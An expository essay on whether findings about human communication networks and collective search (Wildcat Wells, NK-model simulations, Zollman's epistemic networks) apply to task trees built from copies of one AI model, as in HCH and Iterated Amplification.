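# Whether findings about human communication networks apply to task trees built from copies of one AI model

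## Task trees, copies of one model and the human findings in question

A task tree is a way of answering a question too large for one worker. One member splits the question into subquestions, and a separate member answers each one, sometimes after splitting it again. The answers then pass back up to the top. In some proposals for overseeing AI, and in many working systems, every member is a copy of one model. A copy here means a run of the model with the same weights (the numbers that training fixes) as the others. Copies may differ in their prompts, the other text they read (their context) and their random draws.

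Researchers have found that who talks to whom in a group of people changes how widely the group searches and how good its final answer is. The people in those groups differed in what they knew, how they worked and where they started. Copies of one AI model may not differ in these ways, so it is unclear which of the findings apply to them.

### A search game for people and for copies

People and copies of one model have both played Wildcat Wells, a search game that Winter Mason and Duncan Watts introduced in a 2012 experiment. Sixteen players look for the richest spot on a hidden map. In each of fifteen rounds, every player picks a spot, learns its payoff, and sees what three fixed neighbours have picked and earned. Every payoff counts towards the player's score. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026) gave the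 game to sixteen copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. They used the same eight networks as Mason and Watts, and maps of 101 by 101 cells with payoffs from 0 to 100. The original maps are not public, so they had to draw new ones, and they compare the behaviour of people and copies but not their scores.

In later rounds, a player can return to the best cell seen so far or try a part of the map where nobody has looked. Returning is called exploitation because it uses the best known solution, and trying somewhere new is called exploration.

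The choice is hardest on a rugged problem, where many solutions fall short of the best one but no small change improves them. In He and colleagues' most difficult maps, one peak is worth 100, eight lesser peaks start out between 70 and 85, and about half of all cells are worth 20 or less. A player who only steps to better adjacent cells will climb the nearest peak and stay there, because every step from the top leads down. On a smooth problem, which has one peak, the same habit leads to the best cell.

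Network efficiency is a measure of how few steps information needs to cross a group. The usual yardstick is average path length, the number of steps on the shortest route between two members, averaged over all pairs:

ℓ = (1 / n(n − 1)) × Σ d(u, v)

Here n is the number of members, d(u, v) is the number of steps from member u to member v, and the sum runs over every ordered pair of different members. A shorter average path means a more efficient network. If sixteen people are in a line and each may talk only to the person on either side, news takes fifteen steps to get from one end to the other, and ℓ is about 5.7. If everyone may talk to everyone, ℓ is 1. Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025) chose these two arrangements as their extremes in *Copy or collaborate?*, because no connected network of the same size has a longer average path than the line or a shorter one than the fully connected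 group. In the eight Wildcat Wells networks, ℓ ranges from 2.20 to 3.87, although every player has exactly three neighbours.

The disputed finding is that on rugged problems, a group with a slower network may search more widely and end with a better solution. The proposed reason is that a decent early solution takes longer to reach everyone, so more members keep searching on their own. Lazer and Friedman found this effect in simulated groups (*The Parable of the Hare and the Tortoise*), and Brackbill and Centola (2020) found it in competing teams of data scientists (*Impact of network structure on collective learning*). But in Mason and Watts's experiment, people playing Wildcat Wells did better on the faster networks.

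### Factored cognition and HCH

The idea of splitting a problem among copies of one worker is older than the AI systems that now do it. *Factored Cognition*, a project description from the research nonprofit Ought, gives the example of a person with a computer and fifteen minutes, which is enough time to look up facts and weigh some considerations but not to learn an unfamiliar branch of physics. The person can hand up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves, who have the same abilities, motivation and fifteen minutes but work so fast that their answers arrive immediately. If each copy can do the same, two levels supply up to 10,100 helpers. Factored cognition is the hypothesis that hard thinking can be done this way, in small and mostly independent pieces, without any contributor needing to see the whole problem.

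The unlimited version comes from *Humans Consulting HCH*, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote in January 2016 and later reposted (paulfchristiano, 2018). Christiano imagines a man named Hugh who has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. HCH is a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH".

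If Hugh just passes each question along, nobody does any work. Vaniver, a commenter on paulfchristiano's post, gives a rule that avoids this, in which Hugh answers whatever he can and splits whatever is too complicated. Faced with a mathematical conjecture, he might see that he could prove it using lemmas A, B and C, and ask for each one separately. The copy who receives A might then ask for three smaller lemmas. It is unclear how much a tree of this kind could do. Another commenter, cousin_it, asked about a tree with ten levels of people, each with ten questions and one day, or roughly 1.1 billion days of work in total. Christiano estimated that this might be about enough to get from no calculus to general relativity, at least with some extra machinery, and granted that most people were less hopeful. Cousin_it replied that one day is too short even to become fluent in calculus.

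HCH uses copies of one person, where a real organisation would hire specialists, because it is primarily a definition. Christiano wanted a precise meaning for "a human's enlightened judgment", roughly what a given person would conclude after far more thought than anyone has time for. A specialist in the tree would bring in someone else's judgement.

Nobody can copy Hugh, so in practice a trained model takes his place. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a procedure for this called Iterated Amplification. A person, H, receives a question, thinks of a useful subquestion and passes it to a copy of the current model, X. After several subquestions, H answers the original question. X then trains on these questions and answers until it can give similar answers on its own, and H repeats the process with copies of the improved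 X. At first X answers at random, so H does all the useful work. The researcher Beth Barnes, on the podcast AXRP (2021), described the process as growing a tree. One model learns to imitate a person on small tasks, and the next learns to imitate the person working with the first model, which is equivalent to a tree of depth two. This can be repeated until a single model imitates all of HCH.

H does not have to be a person. Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five small algorithmic tasks, using a hand-written program as H and training a second model to imitate the program's choices, so models did both the splitting and the answering. This method uses the tree only during training, and the finished X answers directly, whereas a system that divides up a task while it runs still uses a tree after training.

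Christiano and colleagues also argue that copies of X are in several ways easier to coordinate than a team of people. The copies need not work at the same time, and because training aims them only at the problem in front of them, there are no office politics or conflicting preferences to manage. That seems right, but people in a team also bring different training, facts and hunches. A designer who uses copies instead might lose that variety, which the list of advantages leaves out.

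### Four kinds of diversity

Four sorts of difference between members matter for the findings about groups:

- Starting-point diversity: members begin from different candidate solutions, even if they all follow the same rule from then on. Sixteen players who open Wildcat Wells in sixteen parts of the map have it.
- Information diversity: members hold different facts or see different parts of the problem. Two analysts are comparing plans for a transit system, and one has the passenger records while the other has the construction bids.
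- Skill diversity: members use different methods, so they see different next steps from the same position. In an example from Akçakır and colleagues, a cardiologist picks up signs of a heart problem more easily than a gastroenterologist does from the same information.
- Prior diversity: members start with different beliefs about which option is best. Two doctors have read the same inconclusive trials, one expects the new drug to work better and the other trusts the old one, and between them they try both.

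Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2026), in *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups*, a review of research on groups of people and AI systems, trace the case for skill diversity to Lu Hong and Scott Page, who argued in 2004 that a group with varied methods can beat a group of individually stronger but more similar members. The review adds that the benefit has a limit, past which differences mostly cause friction. The simulation by Akçakır and colleagues has a simple mechanism for the benefit. Each simulated member has one of 100 skills and can see the payoffs of adjacent cells, plus those of cells somewhat further off that match its skill. When it collaborates, it also learns about the cells that match its neighbours' skills. If everyone had the same skill, collaboration would therefore reveal nothing.

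Copies start out in roughly that position. Their methods and initial leanings come from the same weights, and two copies that read the same text assign the same probabilities to every possible next word, so they lack skill diversity and prior diversity. A prompt may still draw out different parts of what the model has learned, for instance by telling one copy to reason like an accountant and another like an engineer, but experiments have to show whether that produces different methods or only different wording. Information diversity is much easier to create because it depends on context, and a designer can give two copies different documents just as a manager can give them to two people.

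How much the copies' starting points vary depends on the prompt and on random draws. In the first round of Wildcat Wells, the sixteen copies that He and colleagues ran by default read the same rules and have no history, so their prompts differ only in the numbers that label the members. Any variety in their opening moves has to come from those labels or from chance, and chance adds variety only to the extent that the model spreads its probability across cells. If a copy picks cell i with probability pᵢ, two independent copies pick the same cell with probability Σ pᵢ². This is 1 in 10,201 if each copy chooses evenly among all 10,201 cells. If the model instead picks one particular cell 60 per cent of the time, two copies coincide at least 36 per cent of the time, and on average nine or ten of the sixteen open in that cell.

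From the second round on, each copy also reads the histories of its own three neighbours, so the copies' contexts can diverge. But these differences come from the earlier picks. If all sixteen had picked the same cell first, they would all see the same payoff from every neighbour, and the second-round picks would again depend on the labels and on chance.

### How a task tree differs from a network of peers

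A task tree would be an unusual network by the standards of these studies even if its members were sixteen quite different people. Members usually do not see the work of their siblings, the members who answer other parts of the same question. In the basic design that Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* describes, a worker sees one workspace, which holds a question, the subquestions that the worker has asked so far and the replies. Anything from elsewhere in the tree has to come through the parent, the member who asked the question. Christiano and colleagues built this separation into the model itself by leaving out the component that would have let questions in the same batch influence one another, reasoning that questions should be independent. One drawback of the separation is repeated work. Vaniver points out in a comment on paulfchristiano's post that a tree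 might prove the same lemma thousands of times in different branches.

Average path length (ℓ) is a poor guide to how information moves through such a structure. A parent with fifteen children has an ℓ of 1.875, shorter than any of the Wildcat Wells networks, yet no child receives anything from another unless the parent passes it on. Some designs loosen the rule. Ought discusses follow-up messages to a worker who has already replied, pointers that let a worker pass on material without opening it, and a command that displays the whole tree for inspection.

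Siblings also usually get different subquestions. A player in Wildcat Wells can copy a neighbour's cell because all sixteen players are searching the same map, but a member estimating the cost of a transit system cannot use a sibling's passenger forecast as its answer. Groups usually settle too early on a mediocre solution because their members copy each other. Siblings mostly can't do this, so there is much less reason to slow communication down. Fast communication also loses its main benefit, because a good answer to one subquestion is rarely a good answer to another.

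Another difference is that one member of a task tree decides how to split the task, whereas nobody in Wildcat Wells assigns regions of the map. Ought warns that one person's mistake at the top of a tree makes the overall answer wrong, and a poor split can do damage even when every worker below does a sensible job on the piece they can see. Since no one sees the whole task, such a failure may go unnoticed.

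Variety could therefore help in two separate places, for different reasons. Among the members who answer the pieces, it would mainly protect against error. Christiano and colleagues observed that accuracy fell slightly with each added level of splitting, because one correct answer at the top requires several correct answers underneath. If a question needs ten pieces and a copy gets each one right 95 per cent of the time, all ten are right about 60 per cent of the time. With three attempts at each piece and a majority vote, that figure rises to about 93 per cent if the attempts fail independently, but stays at about 60 per cent if the copies always fail on the same pieces.

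Choosing how to split a question is closer to the search in the human studies. If a plan for assessing a transit system covers only its financial cost, the answer will leave out disruption during construction, however accurately the members below do their calculations. A mathematician who plans a proof around lemmas A, B and C may find that A is false and that no small change improves the plan, even though a very different set of lemmas would have worked. Choosing a split can in this sense be a rugged problem, and copies that each propose a split of the same question are searching one map, as the sixteen players were. A designer can decide whether and how soon the copies see each other's proposals. The experiments by Christiano and colleagues cannot show what difference that would make, because their hand-written program supplied a workable split for every task.

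## What simulations show about the differences a network effect needs

Copies that propose splits of the same question might do better if they see each other's proposals late, depending on why slow networks help. Simulations are a good way to find out why, because the programmer decides exactly how the members differ. In the best-known simulation, by Lazer and Friedman, the members hardly differ.

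### Identical searchers with different starting points

Lazer and Friedman simulate a group of 100 agents, in which every solution is a string of 20 digits, each 0 or 1. A digit can stand for a yes-or-no decision in a plan, such as whether an assessment of a transit system includes a question about disruption during construction. Twenty such decisions allow about a million (2²⁰) different plans.

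The scores come from the NK model, which biologists first used to describe how genes affect one another. N is the number of digits, and K is how many other digits each one depends on:

score = (1 / N) × Σ cᵢ

Here cᵢ is the contribution of digit i. The program draws it as a random number between 0 and 1, separately for each combination of that digit and the K digits it depends on. If K is 0, each digit has one setting that is better whatever the others are, so an agent can improve the digits one at a time until it has the best solution. Lazer and Friedman mainly set K to 5, which makes the problem rugged. Flipping one digit then changes its own contribution and, on average, those of five others, so a change that improves one solution may worsen another.

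Each agent starts with a random string and looks at its neighbours' strings and scores. If any neighbour has a higher score, the agent copies the whole string of the highest-scoring one. If not, it flips one random digit of its own string and keeps the change only if its score goes up.

Over 1,000 problems of this kind, the fully connected group had better solutions in the early rounds, but agents in a line ended with better ones. When K was 0, however, both groups found the best solution, and the fully connected group found it sooner.

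The difference starts in the first round. In a fully connected group of 100, 99 agents can see someone who is doing better, so they all copy the same string, and only the leader tries anything new. That leaves at most two different solutions. In a line, an agent searches if it scores higher than the agents beside it, which happens to one in three agents in the interior and one in two at the ends. About 34 of the 100 therefore go on searching from their own starting points. Lazer and Friedman counted the different solutions still in use over successive rounds, and the number fell much faster in the fully connected group.

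Under the same rule, a hub-and-spoke network, in which every other agent is linked only to a central agent, agrees almost as quickly as a fully connected group. The hub copies the best spoke in one round, and the spokes copy the hub in the next. In a task tree, a parent is such a hub if it collects proposals from its children and sends the best one back to all of them. The children would lose most of their variety in two rounds, even though they never talk to each other.

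Lazer and Friedman's agents are already copies in a sense. They all follow one rule, so they have no skill diversity, and they have no prior diversity because they hold no beliefs about which solutions are promising. At the start they differ only in their strings and their places in the network. Starting-point diversity is therefore enough for a slow network to help, as long as the agents have time to work on their own candidates before they copy someone else's.

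### A worked example with four agents

A made-up problem with three digits is small enough to check by hand. The solution 001 scores 10, and 110 scores 7. Three solutions (010, 100 and 111) score 5, two (011 and 101) score 3, and 000 scores 2. The two peaks are 001 and 110, because changing any one digit of either lowers its score. An agent can climb to 001 only from 000, 011 or 101, the three lowest-scoring solutions.

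Suppose four agents are connected in a line, follow Lazer and Friedman's rule, and start at 010, 111, 011 and 101, in that order. In the first round, the third agent copies the second, which scores 5 to its own 3. The fourth agent sees only the third, which also scores 3, so it flips a digit. One of the three possible flips gives 001, which scores 10, and the other agents copy it over the next three rounds. Each of the other two flips gives a solution that scores 5, from which the only possible improvement is to 7. So the group reaches 10 with probability 1/3. If the same four agents are fully connected, both agents that score 3 immediately copy a solution that scores 5, and the group never reaches 10.

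If all four agents start at 101, nobody has a better neighbour, so each flips a digit and has a one in three chance of landing on 001. If their choices are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (2/3)⁴ = 65/81, or about 80 per cent. The network makes no difference. If all four always flip the same digit, the probability is 1/3, the same as for a single agent. If all four start at 010, they all end at 110 and nobody reaches 10, even if their choices are independent.

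A shared starting point can thus be better or worse than a varied set, depending on whether it happens to be a good one. A fairer comparison averages over all the possible starts:

| How the four agents search | Chance that someone reaches 10 |
|---|---|
| Same random start, same moves | 25% |
| Same random start, independent moves, either network | 43% |
| Separate random starts, fully connected | 43% |
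| Separate random starts, in a line | 48% |
| Separate random starts, no contact until all have stopped | 68% |

On this map, fully connected agents lose nearly all the benefit of separate starting points. Agents connected in a line keep a little of it. The agents do best if they finish their searches alone and then compare results, so that all four can adopt the best one.

The example is too short to show what could happen if identical agents made different first moves on a larger problem. Suppose one agent climbs from 3 to 5 on the way to a peak worth 7, while another climbs from 3 to 4 on the way to a peak worth 10. In a fully connected group, the second agent gives up its route in the next round. In a line with a third agent between them, the second agent gets at least one more try before that happens. Independent random moves can therefore create variety that a slow network preserves,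 even if all the agents start in the same place. But if a model strongly prefers one change, a group of its copies is closer to the top row of the table than to the second.

### The rule for copying

Lazer and Friedman's agents always copy the best neighbour they can see. Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, found that a different rule reverses the result. Their groups also had 100 members with random starting solutions, and everyone in a group followed the same rule. Each member sampled three or nine of its contacts at random. It considered the highest-scoring solution under the "best member" rule and the most common one under the "conformity" rule, where it searched alone if all were equally common. Under either rule, it switched only if the solution beat its own, and otherwise tried changing one digit.

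Barkoczi and Galesic simulated groups solving rugged problems (N = 15, K = 7) on ten networks. With samples of three, groups that copied the best member did better on slow networks than on fast ones, while groups that copied the most common solution did better on fast networks. The correlation between a network's diameter (the number of steps between its two most distant members) and the group's average score was 0.83 for copying the best member and −0.77 for copying the most common solution. Ten networks is a small sample, and several had the same diameter, but the reversal is clear. Copying the most common solution also gave the better final score in every network.

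In this model, conformity delays agreement at the start. There are 32,768 possible solutions, so the chance that any two of three sampled members begin with the same one is about 1 in 11,000. Nearly everyone therefore starts by searching alone, and copying becomes common only after several members have arrived at the same solution. A fast network then helps spread it. The same process might also explain why people in Mason and Watts's experiment did better on fast networks, because they were more likely to copy a solution that two or three of their neighbours shared.

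None of this requires members who differ in skill or belief, and a designer can give copies whichever copying rule seems best. But the delay depends on members starting with very different proposals. Suppose a model makes the same opening proposal 60 per cent of the time. By the same arithmetic, that proposal would be the most common one in about 65 per cent of samples of three from the first round. Any copy with a lower-scoring proposal would probably drop it at once. Conformity could therefore cause early agreement among copies that start with similar proposals, even though it prevents early agreement in the simulation.

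### Where to put different starting points

If a designer can give copies only a few different starting points, it also matters which copies get which. *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network* (Gomez and Lazer, 2019) simulates 100 agents in a ring, each linked to the two nearest agents on each side. In one set of simulations, all the agents searched in the same way but had only five starting solutions between them. Gomez and Lazer call this diversity of knowledge. It is starting-point diversity in the sense used here, because an agent's knowledge consists of its current solution and that solution's score.

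Gomez and Lazer compared several ways of distributing five starting solutions among agents, using 10,000 rugged problems. The arrangements ranged from five solid blocks of 20 neighbouring agents, each block sharing one solution, to random scattering. The blocks did worse in the short run and best in the long run. An agent inside a block at first sees only its own starting solution, so it has nothing better to copy and has to search. In the scattered arrangement, most agents immediately see a better solution and copy it, even if it is mediocre. Gomez and Lazer call this an "all or nothing" trade-off because only the solid blocks showed the long-run benefit.

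This result carries over to copies more easily than most because the agents already share one method. In a task tree, a designer could give each branch its own overall plan and let the members of a branch share their work, but prevent communication between branches until each had developed its plan. If every branch contained a mix of all the plans, the agents would probably agree sooner, but on a worse plan. The designer would still need a source of different plans. The simulation starts with five random strings, whereas five plans from one model may be versions of the same idea.

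### Combining different skills

Copying can only spread solutions that somebody has already found. Members with different skills can also help each other find new ones, and Akçakır and colleagues separate the two activities in their simulation. Sixteen agents search a rugged map of the kind used in Wildcat Wells. On each turn, an agent collaborates with probability p and copies with probability 1 − p. When it copies, it considers moving to a neighbour's cell. When it collaborates, it in effect considers the steps its neighbours would see if they were in its position.

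When the agents only copied, those in a line did better than those in a fully connected group, as in Lazer and Friedman's model. When they only collaborated, the fully connected group did better, both in its average score and in the best solution anyone found. At some mix of copying and collaborating, the two networks did equally well. On rugged maps, the best solution found by a fully connected group that only copied was worse than the best found by the same agents working alone, which a comparison between networks can miss. The group's average score was still higher, because everyone in it ended up with the best solution it found.

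Since collaboration reveals nothing when everyone has the same skill, the advantage of full connection should then vanish too. Akçakır and colleagues do not report this as a result, but it follows from their rules. An agent at position x with skill k can see:

working alone: A(x) ∪ S(k, x)

collaborating: A(x) ∪ S(k, x) ∪ S(k₁, x) ∪ S(k₂, x) ∪ …

Here A(x) is the agent's own cell and the cells that touch it, and S(k, x) is the set of cells within six units of x that match skill k. The skills k₁, k₂ and so on belong to the agent's neighbours. All the sets are centred on the agent's own position, so the neighbours' positions make no difference. If every neighbour has skill k, each added set is one the agent can already see, and the second line reduces to the first.

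Away from the edge of the map, about 104 cells lie within six units of the agent's cell without touching it. Each has a 1 in 100 chance of matching a given skill, so an agent on its own sees about one extra cell. An agent with two neighbours in a line network sees about three, and an agent with fifteen neighbours in a fully connected network sees about fifteen. If all sixteen agents have the same skill, each sees about one extra cell in either network.

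For copies with a single method, then, collaborating is the same as searching alone. At p = 1 the line and the fully connected group should perform identically, and at lower values of p collaboration can help only by making copying less frequent. The published main results all use 100 skills, so they do not test this. Reducing the number of skills on the map to one would not be quite the same test, because every cell would then match every agent, and each agent could see all the cells within six units. The agents would search much better, but they would still learn nothing from each other by collaborating.

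Akçakır and colleagues also had the agents collaborate for some rounds and then copy for the rest. After even one round of collaboration, the fully connected group beat the line. Part of this result should hold for copies of one model. Because the copies all have the same skill, collaborating first and copying later becomes searching alone first and copying later, which did best in the four-agent example. The copies would still need to start in different places or make different moves, but they wouldn't need different skills.

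Gomez and Lazer reached a similar conclusion about skills in their other set of simulations. Half the agents used one search method and half used another, and the two methods never led to the same new solutions from the same position. The average final score was 0.47 out of 1 when the two types were in separate blocks of 50, and 0.95 when they alternated around the ring. The scale exaggerates the gap somewhat because Gomez and Lazer raise the raw scores to the tenth power, so 0.47 corresponds to roughly 93 per cent of the maximum raw score. Even so, only the alternating arrangement usually came close to the best possible solution.

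The three-digit problem shows why mixing methods helps. An agent that flips one digit at a time is stuck at 110, and ten more agents with the same method would be stuck there too. An agent that flips all three digits at once would go straight from 110 to 001, and the first agent could then copy the result. The second method is worse from most positions, but it is useful because it gets stuck at different positions from the first.

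Skill diversity doesn't always help, however. Baumann, Czaplicka and Rahwan (2023), in *Network Structure shapes the Impact of Diversity in Collective Learning*, compared groups of 1,000 identical agents with groups divided into skill classes, sometimes 20 or more. On simple tasks, all the groups found their best solutions, but the diverse ones took longer. On complex tasks, the identical groups did better than the diverse ones when each agent had about four links, but worse when each had about 40. The identical groups' final scores fell as the number of links rose, which fits Lazer and Friedman's result.

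Unlike the two previous models, Baumann and colleagues' model also lets an agent's skill determine how much it can get out of a solution, so the same solution may be excellent for one agent and poor for another. Copying is then riskier for diverse agents, and in a sparse network they have few neighbours they can learn anything useful from. This assumption fits a research group in which a linguist and a mathematician take on different parts of a project better than it fits a task tree, where the correctness of a proof or a cost estimate does not depend on which copy wrote it. The identical agents are therefore the better guide to copies, and for them the model gives no reason to add links on a complex task.

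### Different beliefs and misleading evidence

In all these simulations, an agent learns a solution's true score as soon as it tries it, but evidence is often noisier. The philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled groups that learn from noisy evidence, and *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) describes and tests his models. In these models, doctors know that an old drug works half the time, but not whether a new drug is slightly better or slightly worse. Each doctor starts with a random degree of belief that the new drug is better, and prescribes it if that belief is above 0.5. Every round, each doctor treats a batch of patients, sees their own and their neighbours' results, and updates their belief by Bayes' rule.

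In Zollman's simulations, doctors choose between an old drug and a new one, and trials of the old drug give no information about the new one. If every doctor comes to prefer the old drug, the group stops learning, even if the new drug is better. This happened more often in fully connected groups, because one unlucky run of results reached everybody at once. In a ring, where each doctor has only two neighbours, some doctors didn't see those results and kept testing the new drug. The sparse groups took longer to settle on a drug but chose the better one more often.

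If the doctors are copies with the same initial belief, and that belief is below 0.5, none of them ever tries the new drug, whatever network connects them. With random beliefs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance that all ten doctors start below 0.5 is only 1 in 1,024.

If the shared belief is above 0.5, the network matters a good deal. Suppose that the new drug works 50.1 per cent of the time and that the doctors are comparing this possibility with 49.9 per cent, as in Zollman's original model. Bayes' rule then becomes:

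new odds = old odds × (0.501 / 0.499)^(successes − failures)

In a hypothetical case, ten doctors all start at 0.55 and treat 1,000 patients each. They give up on the new drug if the failures they see outnumber the successes by more than 50. In a fully connected group, all ten see the same 10,000 results, and there is about a 24 per cent chance that they all abandon the new drug after a single round, even though it is better. In a ring, each doctor sees 3,000 results and has about a 15 per cent chance of giving up, but the chance that all ten do so is at most about 3 per cent.

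Under these assumptions, a sparse network can protect a group whose members all start with the same prior, as long as they collect separate data. Differences in priors also protect a group, especially a fully connected one. If ten doctors start with random beliefs, the most confident typically starts at about 0.9, and one bad round is far too little evidence to change that doctor's mind. Copies with the same prior and the same data have no such holdout, because their beliefs all change at the same time.

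Rosenstock and colleagues reran Zollman's model with many other settings and found that the advantage of sparse networks shrinks or disappears when learning is easier. For ten agents with 1,000 trials each per round, the advantage was under 2 percentage points when the better option worked 51 per cent of the time, and they found no advantage from 52.5 per cent upwards. Larger groups also gained less from sparse networks. With 100 agents and a better option that worked 50.1 per cent of the time, the fully connected group settled on that option in 99.12 per cent of runs and the ring did so in all of them, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the fully connected group.

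Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the effect reverse in this model, so the objection is about how often the effect matters and what its drawbacks are. They also point out that a group short of good evidence has better options than hiding some of it. Its members could test both alternatives for longer, or require more data before ruling one out. These remedies seem more natural for copies, because a designer can instruct some of them to keep testing the less popular option. In a related model whose members explored more on their own, full connection gave better results than a ring.

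### Transient diversity

A successful group needs what Zollman calls transient diversity, which is variety that lasts long enough for the group to explore the alternatives, but not so long that it never agrees. Smaldino, Moser and colleagues (2024) argue in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* that this one idea explains results from many different models. Besides sparse networks and varied starting points, they list noisy communication, infrequent contact, varied search methods, distrust between subgroups and reluctance to give up one's own solution. All of these take time, but they improve the final answer by keeping more solutions under consideration.

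Smaldino and colleagues set out limits to the principle. It applies to problems that are too hard for one member to solve by trial and error, and it assumes that members share a goal and agree on which solutions are better. The effects of the mechanisms that preserve variety also don't simply add up. If something else already preserves variety, a fast network may be better than a slow one, and a group of very stubborn members in a very sparse network may never agree.

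Varied starting points and search methods create variety among agents, while sparse networks, infrequent contact and stubbornness only prolong it. This distinction matters for copies of one model, because prolonging variety does nothing for copies that already hold the same solution and make the same moves. In one model that Smaldino and colleagues describe, communication noise also creates no variety between agents with the same solution, because an agent that miscopies part of a solution keeps the corresponding part of its own.

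A designer who slows communication among copies without checking how much they differ may lose time without any benefit. Nearly all the simulations avoid this problem by starting with random strings, positions or beliefs. The table lists what each effect requires.

| Effect in the simulations | Differences required | Can copies have them? |
|---|---|---|
| When members copy the best solution, slower networks find better ones on rugged problems | Different starting points, or independent moves that soon lead to different places | Yes, if the designer assigns the starts or the model's choices vary enough |
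| When members copy the most common solution, faster networks do better | Starting points far enough apart that early agreement is rare | Yes, but a strong shared preference would remove the delay |
| Keeping members with the same starting point together helps in the long run | Several starting points; one method is enough | Yes, for example one plan per branch |
| When members combine skills, denser networks do better | Skill diversity | Not from shared weights alone; prompts or roles would have to produce different methods |
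| Sparse networks protect a group from misleading data | Separate data; varied priors give extra protection | Separate data, yes; varied priors, not by default |

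## Experiments with human groups

Unlike simulated agents, people already differ from one another when an experiment begins, and researchers can usually control only a few of these differences. Fast communication helped groups in some experiments and hurt them in others.

### Faster networks earned more on a map

Mason and Watts (2012), in *Collaborative learning in networks*, ran 256 web-based experiments with groups of 16 people playing Wildcat Wells. In each of the 29 sessions from this work that He and colleagues describe, a group played eight games, one on each of the eight networks, with a new map every time. The fast and slow networks therefore had the same players. Players also had the same number of neighbours on every network, so nobody saw more results per round on a fast one. The average path was 1.67 steps longer in the slowest network than in the fastest, which is a delay of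 at least one or two rounds in a 15-round game.

Groups on the faster networks earned more, even though the maps had the kind of ruggedness that should have favoured slower networks. Groups that shared results also did better on average than people searching alone.

Mason and Watts attribute this to how individuals chose between exploring and exploiting, which depended on the network, strategic considerations, and how much higher the best peak was than the lesser ones. As He and colleagues summarise the argument, people copied their neighbours only partially and noisily, unlike the agents in Lazer and Friedman's simulation. This left enough variety in the group for fast communication to be useful. For example, a player who sees that a neighbour has scored 80 might pick a cell a few squares away on the map, which combines copying with exploring and can lead to a higher score.

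The strategic part comes from the scoring, since exploring costs the person who does it. Suppose a player has a cell worth 80, ten rounds remain after this one, and a failed attempt elsewhere earns 30. Finding the peak worth 100 would bring 20 extra points in each of eleven rounds, or 220 in all, while a failure would cost 50. Exploring is worthwhile for the player if:

p × 220 > (1 − p) × 50

For a player counting only their own points, the attempt is worth making if p, the chance of finding the peak, is above about 19 per cent, or above 56 per cent when only one round is left after this one. If the other fifteen players also have cells worth 80 and can copy the discovery from the next round on, the group gains 3,220 points from a success, and the attempt is worth making for the group at a chance of about 1.5 per cent. A player who wants the highest personal score will therefore explore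 much less than is best for the group.

A designer can tell all copies of one model to maximise the group's total, so they need not have this conflict, and the strategic part of the explanation may not apply to them. The noisy copying depends on human habits that a model may or may not share.

### Slower networks won on a statistical problem

Brackbill and Centola got the opposite result with 180 people trained in statistics, recruited from universities and data science forums. Each participant chose which variables to include in a predictive model. In one trial, the model had to predict a large company's weekly sales from up to 14 variables, which allows 2¹⁴ = 16,384 different models.

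Each of the eight trials had two groups working on the same problem. One group was fully connected, and the other formed a ring in which members saw only the work of the four people nearest to them. Seven trials had ten people in each group, and the last had twenty. The researchers assigned the starting models at random and gave both groups in a trial the same set.

In each of 15 rounds, a participant could add or remove one variable, or replace their whole model with one they could see. If a change made the predictions worse, the software restored the previous model. To give everyone the same amount to read, the researchers showed people in the fully connected groups only the best four of their nine colleagues' models. This equalised the quantity of information but not its quality, because those four models will usually be better than the models of the four nearest colleagues.

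After the first round, the average model in the fully connected groups was 69 per cent better than in the rings. By the last round, the ring was ahead in all eight trials, on both its average model and its best one. The ring's best model was on average 20 per cent better than the fully connected group's. The rings found the best possible model in four trials, and the fully connected groups never did. Brackbill and Centola report a p-value of 0.008, the lowest their test can give with eight pairs. If the network made no difference, the chance that the same network would win all eight trials is 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 1 in 128.

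People in the rings and the fully connected groups spent about the same share of their moves exploring (p = 0.95), but they differed in where they explored. In the fully connected groups, 64 per cent of participants copied the best available model in the first round. Six people who hold the same 14-variable model have only 14 possible next steps among them, whereas six people with very different models have up to 84. Members of the rings discovered 36 per cent more models. By the end, 84 per cent of them had a better model than the best one in the matching fully connected group.

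A designer could reproduce much of this variety with copies of one AI model. The researchers gave participants different random starting models, and could have given the same ones to the copies. But participants also used their own judgement, helped by graphs and statistical tools, to decide which variable to change next. Two people with the same starting model might make different changes, and the results don't separate this variety from the variety the researchers assigned.

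### Why the two experiments disagree

Brackbill and Centola designed their task to match Lazer and Friedman's simulation. They argue that earlier studies reached conflicting results because those studies relaxed some of the simulation's conditions. The Wildcat Wells task relaxes several of these conditions at once.

The most important difference is probably which moves were allowed. In Wildcat Wells, a player stuck on a mediocre peak could try any other cell in the next round. The data scientists could change only one variable at a time, so they could make a large jump only by copying someone. Agreeing too early is much worse when nobody can leave the shared solution afterwards. *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (Derex and Boyd, 2016) gives this as the reason its results also differ from those of Mason and Watts.

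Copying also worked differently. A data scientist who copied got an exact replacement and lost the old model, while a Wildcat Wells player could pick a cell close to a neighbour's. In simulations by Barkoczi and Galesic, changing the copying rule was enough to reverse which networks did better. Random error alone probably doesn't explain the difference in results, though. Brackbill and Centola ran additional simulations in which agents sometimes moved to worse solutions at random, and the networks behaved much as before.

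The scoring in Wildcat Wells also favours fast networks because every round counts. A group that is 69 per cent ahead after the first round keeps the points from that lead even if another group overtakes it later.

Finally, the two studies compared different networks. In a ring of ten where everyone has four neighbours, each person is one step from four people, two steps from another four and three steps from the last one:

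ℓ = (4 × 1 + 4 × 2 + 1 × 3) / 9 ≈ 1.67

In seven of the eight trials, the slow network had a shorter average path than the fastest Wildcat Wells network (ℓ = 2.20). Smaller groups naturally have shorter paths, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, groups might do best somewhere between full connection and a long chain, in which case both results could be right.

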